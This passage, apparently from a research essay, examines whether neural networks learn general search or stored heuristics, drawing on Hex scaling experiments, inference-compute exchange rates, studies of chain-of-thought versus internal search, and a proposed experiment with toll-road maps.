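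Even if all the missing skills required search, the slope of the loss curve would not show it. The higher loss floor doesn't help much either, because some text is unpredictable for any model and nobody knows how low the loss on ordinary text could go.

Michaud also contrasts two kinds of mechanism that a network might lack. Scaling adds sparse ones, each useful for only a few predictions. Others would be useful almost everywhere but are hard to learn, and Michaud guesses that reinforcement learning adds these. A plausible example is noticing that an approach has failed and going back to an earlier step. Published text seldom records its author's abandoned attempts, so a model could predict text well without this mechanism.

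The guess fits Minniti and colleagues' ratio, in which a very difficult skill can come late even if it is common. It also suggests comparing how widely gains spread after more pretraining and after reinforcement learning, since a new sparse skill should improve a few kinds of task, while a general search procedure should improve many at once. A broad gain after reinforcement learning wouldn't prove that the training had created the procedure, though, because it might only have made the model use an existing one more often.

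### Exchanging training for search

Another approach is to measure how much run-time computation can replace a given amount of training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the size of the tree search they used at run time.

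On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. This trade-off held until the search looked at only one position. Jones had thought of run-time computation as much less demanding than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across the whole range of positions. Hubinger and colleagues expressed the same difference by dividing the training budget by N. But an agent trains once and searches at every move, so the better choice depends on how many moves it will play.

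In the same experiments, the minimum training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's piece, so the number of possible arrangements rises by a factor of 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. A network with a separate entry for each position could not have reached perfect play with only seven times the training. But the agents used both a learned network and a tree search, so the result doesn't show whether shared skills or search kept the increase in training so small.

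Reasoning models show a similar trade-off between training and inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the strongest models in different ranges of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. The models with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, which is close to the ratio in Hex. The paper gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token counts don't support that figure.

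These models also differed in age and design, so the comparison is much less controlled than Jones's. The exchange had limits too, since scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

The value of extra tokens also varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. One exchange rate therefore can't describe all of a model's tasks.

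If developers know how much computation a model will have at run time, they can plan its training accordingly. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 language models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They let each model try a task k times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

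If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and 99.4% with a hundred. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same computation. Roberts and colleagues found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

Under the quantization model, it can be better to store fewer skills and make more attempts. But the formula assumes that recognizing the correct attempt takes no work, when this is often the hard part. Repeated attempts also don't help when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, as it is when the model lacks a skill it needs and can't work it out.

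### When more computation isn't more search

A model can use more tokens without comparing more alternatives. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI's published charts for o1 plot computation on a logarithmic axis, so a steady rise in accuracy requires exponentially more computation. Blind search would behave much like this, because each doubling of the number of candidates supplies only one more bit. But a set of tasks that vary in length could produce the same curve even if the model never searched, because each increase in the token budget would let it finish some longer tasks.

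The distinction matters for tests of agents. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares models with human workers, for whom a task twice as long costs about twice as much. It expects models to follow roughly the same line on short tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, found such a relationship in cybersecurity and software tasks, where the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. An agent could use all those tokens to apply familiar skills one after another.

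Some of the institute's other results are harder to explain by length alone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement.

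Feedback that an answer is wrong prompts a model to keep looking but doesn't teach it a new skill, so the difference between the two conditions measures fairly directly how much trial and error contributes. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Submitting several answers helped on every benchmark, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

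Extra steps can also refine one answer without comparing it with any others. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied a simple transformer that estimates the weights of a linear equation from examples. At each step, it corrects its previous estimate. When the prompt at run time is long enough, the error is at most about

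number of features × (1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k)

Here n is the number of examples in each training prompt, k is the number of steps at run time, and H measures how unevenly the task depends on its features. When H = 9, a model trained on 90 examples per prompt has the same bound after one step as a model trained on about 22 has after two, so the extra run-time computation replaces training data without any search.

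More steps can also make the answer worse. If training included too little of some feature, the transformer overcorrects along that feature, and the error can grow at every step. Javanmard and colleagues interpret the features as skills. On that reading, run-time computation helps here only if the library already covers the task reasonably well.

### Written steps and internal search

A model can search in the text it writes or within a single pass through its layers, and these two kinds of search have very different limits. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured both limits with star-shaped networks of points. Several branches of equal length lead away from a centre, and the model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the links.

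Without writing out the steps, a small eight-layer transformer learned to solve problems of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and only a few worked examples in its prompt. Models trained to write out the steps solved 20-step problems, the longest in the test, after 20 training updates.

The number of layers doesn't explain the low limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a design in which a transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which would be 33 for eight layers. The difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models that Xu and colleagues trained on five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, but those trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. In earlier work that mixed short and long problems,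 even small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps.

A wide range of tasks usually includes easy ones, which can reward early, incomplete versions of a search procedure. Diversity may therefore help gradient descent build a search algorithm in small steps, which Hubinger and colleagues worried it could not do. The toy model leaves out this possible advantage for search.

However, written steps don't guarantee search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) trained the same four-layer network in five ways to work out which of two points could be reached from a starting point. One version answered directly, one wrote a proof first, and one received six blank "pause" tokens before answering. The other two fed their own output vectors back in for several steps, which gave them extra passes through the same weights without writing any text.

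Most versions were accurate on problems with three to six links, the range they had trained on. With seven to twelve links, the two recurrent versions did best and the one that wrote proofs did worst. It tended to choose its first step by counting the links into and out of each neighbouring point, a shortcut that often worked in training. The direct and pause-token versions relied on the number of links into each possible answer.

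The recurrent version that had to answer from its internal vectors alone learned to work outwards from the start. When Cheng and Zhang changed a link near the start, the internal state changed early, while changes to links further away took effect only at later steps. Eight of the network's 20 components alone gave the same answer as the full network on 90.9% of longer problems. Without those eight, agreement fell to 52.7%, about chance.

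Written steps worked much better in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Models that had practised a string operation only on its own could use it in sequences of nine operations if they wrote out each step, but did poorly otherwise. The results probably differ because a list of operations specifies what to do next, whereas a network of points requires the model to choose, and Cheng and Zhang's proof-writing version chose with a poor heuristic.

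Tests with and without written steps can still show which tasks need several steps in sequence. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models limited to 32-token answers scored 68–95% on two tests that mainly measured knowledge. Blank tokens are a useful comparison because, according to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), they let a model do more calculations in parallel without lengthening the chain of calculations that depend on one another. If blank tokens help as much as written steps, the task didn't need a long chain.

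### An experiment with maps

A decisive experiment would vary the number of tasks, their frequencies and how much they have in common, while keeping everything else the same. For example, each prompt could list the roads on a map and their tolls, and the network would have to give the cheapest route across. The network could memorize the route for each map or work out a route from the prompt.

Each map would consist of three pieces joined in sequence at single junctions, so the shortest route through a map would always combine the shortest routes through its pieces. In the shared condition, all maps would draw on the same 50 pieces, which allow 125,000 sequences of three. In the other condition, every map would have three new pieces. All the pieces would have the same number of roads and junctions, so that more varied maps would not also be harder.

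Researchers could train networks on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 maps, with either equal or Zipf-distributed frequencies. They would need to run each combination twice, once with the same total training and once with the same training per map, because the toy model depends on N relative to the training budget. That makes 16 conditions, or 80 networks with five random starting points each. Jones trained more small networks than that in about 500 hours of GPU time. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller networks would show how the number of parameters has to grow.

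The researchers would then test each network on its training maps, on new arrangements of familiar pieces, and on maps made entirely of new pieces. A network that had memorized whole routes would succeed only on its training maps. One that had learned a route through each piece would also handle new arrangements. Only a general method would work on new pieces. They could also change one toll on a familiar map so that a different route became cheapest, to see whether the network had stored its answer.

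If success on new pieces rises with the number of maps only when every map has its own pieces, the number of distinct skills would be driving the shift to a general method, as in the toy model with shared skills. If success rises just as much when all the maps share 50 pieces, task diversity would favour a general method even where reuse would be enough, which would support Hubinger and colleagues' original argument. If networks handle new arrangements but never new pieces, they would be relying on a library of heuristics at that scale. And if they succeed only on their training maps, people who expect reuse would be wrong about how these networks learn, even on tasks designed to make reuse easy.

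The Zipf condition could also reveal a mixture of the two pictures. If a network failed after a toll change on a common map but succeeded after one on a rare map, that would mean it stores the common routes and works out the rest. Neumann and Gros cite evidence that frequency matters in a similar problem. A chess transformer solved puzzles better when its training positions were sampled equally than when they were sampled at their frequencies in human games.

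Each condition should also include four versions of the model: one that answers directly, one that receives blank tokens, one that writes out its steps and one that feeds its internal vectors back in. If a general method appears only in the versions with extra sequential steps, the obstacle was too little sequential computation at run time rather than a lack of pressure from diverse tasks.

Even if a network succeeds on new pieces, it may be calculating the answer directly rather than searching. To test this, researchers could look for the network's internal estimate of each route's total toll, raise the estimate for the route it prefers, and see whether it switches to the next cheapest. They could then insert the same maps into a language model's training text, as Huang and colleagues did with other tasks in OLMo, to see whether the result holds when the network is also learning many other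 things.
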